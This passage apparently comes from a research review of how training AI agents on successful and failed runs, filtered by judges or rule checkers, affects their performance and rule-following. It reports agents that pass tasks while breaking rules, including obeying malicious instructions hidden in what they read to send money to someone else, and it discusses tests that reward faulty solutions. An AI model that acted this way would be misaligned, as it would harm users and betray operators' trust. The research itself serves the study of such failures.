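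Adding the good steps from failed runs improved on success filtering by 1.3 points (95 per cent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3). This small gain is probably real, although models trained on the same data with different random seeds also differed by about 1.1 points on average.

More surprisingly, a model trained only on failed runs improved 90 per cent as much as one trained only on successful runs. Both kinds of run apparently contained most of what the model needed to learn, such as how to search a codebase and edit files.

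Removing the steps that the judge marked as harmful from the successful runs made the model worse. On steps that people had labelled, the judge found only 28 per cent of the harmful ones, and about 40 per cent of the steps it marked as harmful were not. In a failed run, removing some good steps along with the bad may be worth it. But success is already good evidence that most of a run's steps were sound, so a weak judge can easily do more harm than good.

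Other developers appear to train on failures without removing steps. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, collected two runs on each of 1,535 tasks and kept 2,852 of the roughly 3,070 runs. The model that produced the runs had passed half of a sample of 100 tasks, so many of the kept runs had probably failed. Training on them still raised another model's success rate on a test of command-line tasks from 41.6 to 55.8 per cent. The paper has no version trained only on successes, so we can't tell whether the failures helped.

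A robot experiment suggests that labelling whole runs can be harmful. In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on successful and failed runs labelled by outcome, then prompted it with the label for success. When every part of a run had the same label, the average success rate fell from the original policy's 49.5 per cent to 40.75 per cent, probably because good early actions in failed runs received the wrong label. When the label changed at the point where the run started to go wrong, the rate was 46 per cent, still below the original policy's. A more elaborate method that used these better labels reached 60.5 per cent.

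### Successes that break rules

An agent can complete its task and still break a rule along the way. Yu (2026), in *Policy-Verified Self-Training*, counted such runs with a program that checks each action against a written policy. Only 1 of 152 successful runs broke a rule in a simulated airline service desk, compared with 71 of 570 in simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

These figures need correction. In the airline runs, the checker blocked forbidden actions as the agent attempted them. Without it, 10 of 189 successes broke a rule. In the other tasks, 26 of the 71 apparent violations were legitimate actions that the checker had refused, which leaves 45, or about 8 per cent of the successes.

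Some of the remaining difference comes from how each test defines success. The airline test compares the final database with the correct one, so a forbidden change to a booking usually counts as a failure. The other tasks included malicious instructions hidden in the information the agent read. An agent could pay a bill as requested, obey a hidden instruction to send money to someone else, and still pass. Even in the airline test, 17 of 98 successful runs broke a rule with a different model and no active checker.

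Yu then trained a model of 8 billion parameters on its own runs and tested it on new tasks with the checker turned off:

| Training | Runs that broke a rule | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
| Successful runs | 30.8% | 5.4% | 35.4% |
| Successful runs that followed the rules | 28.8% | 5.5% | 40.2% |
| The same, then runs that broke rules as bad examples | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |
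| The same, then failed runs that followed the rules as bad examples | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |

Removing rule-breaking runs from the successes made little difference, since most successes already followed the rules. The large improvement came from training the model to make rule-abiding successes more likely and rule-breaking runs less likely. Using failures that broke no rules as the bad examples didn't have the same effect, so the improvement depended on the violations. Most violations occur in runs that fail, so keeping only successful runs discards most of this information.

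The model improved partly by avoiding certain actions. It stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success rate on new travel tasks that required them fell from 64.3 per cent to zero. The same checker chose the training examples and measured the result, so the model may have learned the checker's mistakes along with the rules.

### When a pass is good enough

Filtering for successful runs is most trustworthy when passing the test requires nearly everything the developer wants, as in the airline task, which uses an exact database check. Russo's guarantee covers only the pass rate, so the developer needs a separate check for rules or code that the test ignores, even if most successful runs would pass that check.

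A test that is adequate for easy tasks can be a poor way to select examples from hard ones. Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's runs pass with a faulty solution, whatever the task. On an easy task where another 80 per cent pass with a correct solution, about one success in forty is faulty. On a hard task where only 2 per cent pass with a correct solution, half of the successes are faulty. A developer who keeps sampling until a hard task yields enough successes will collect many bad examples, and may want to inspect those runs or strengthen the tests before training on them.

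The learner's existing ability also matters. Slinko and colleagues used runs from the SWE-smith collection, and even the failed ones greatly improved a model that had solved 7 per cent of tasks. In *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6's score on the same benchmark fell from 60.8 to 40.4 per cent after training on 66,000 SWE-smith runs. The comparison is loose because the two experiments selected their runs differently. But GLM-4.6 was copying runs produced by an older Claude model, and a strong learner may have little to learn even from a demonstrator's successful runs, although a weak learner can gain from the failed ones.
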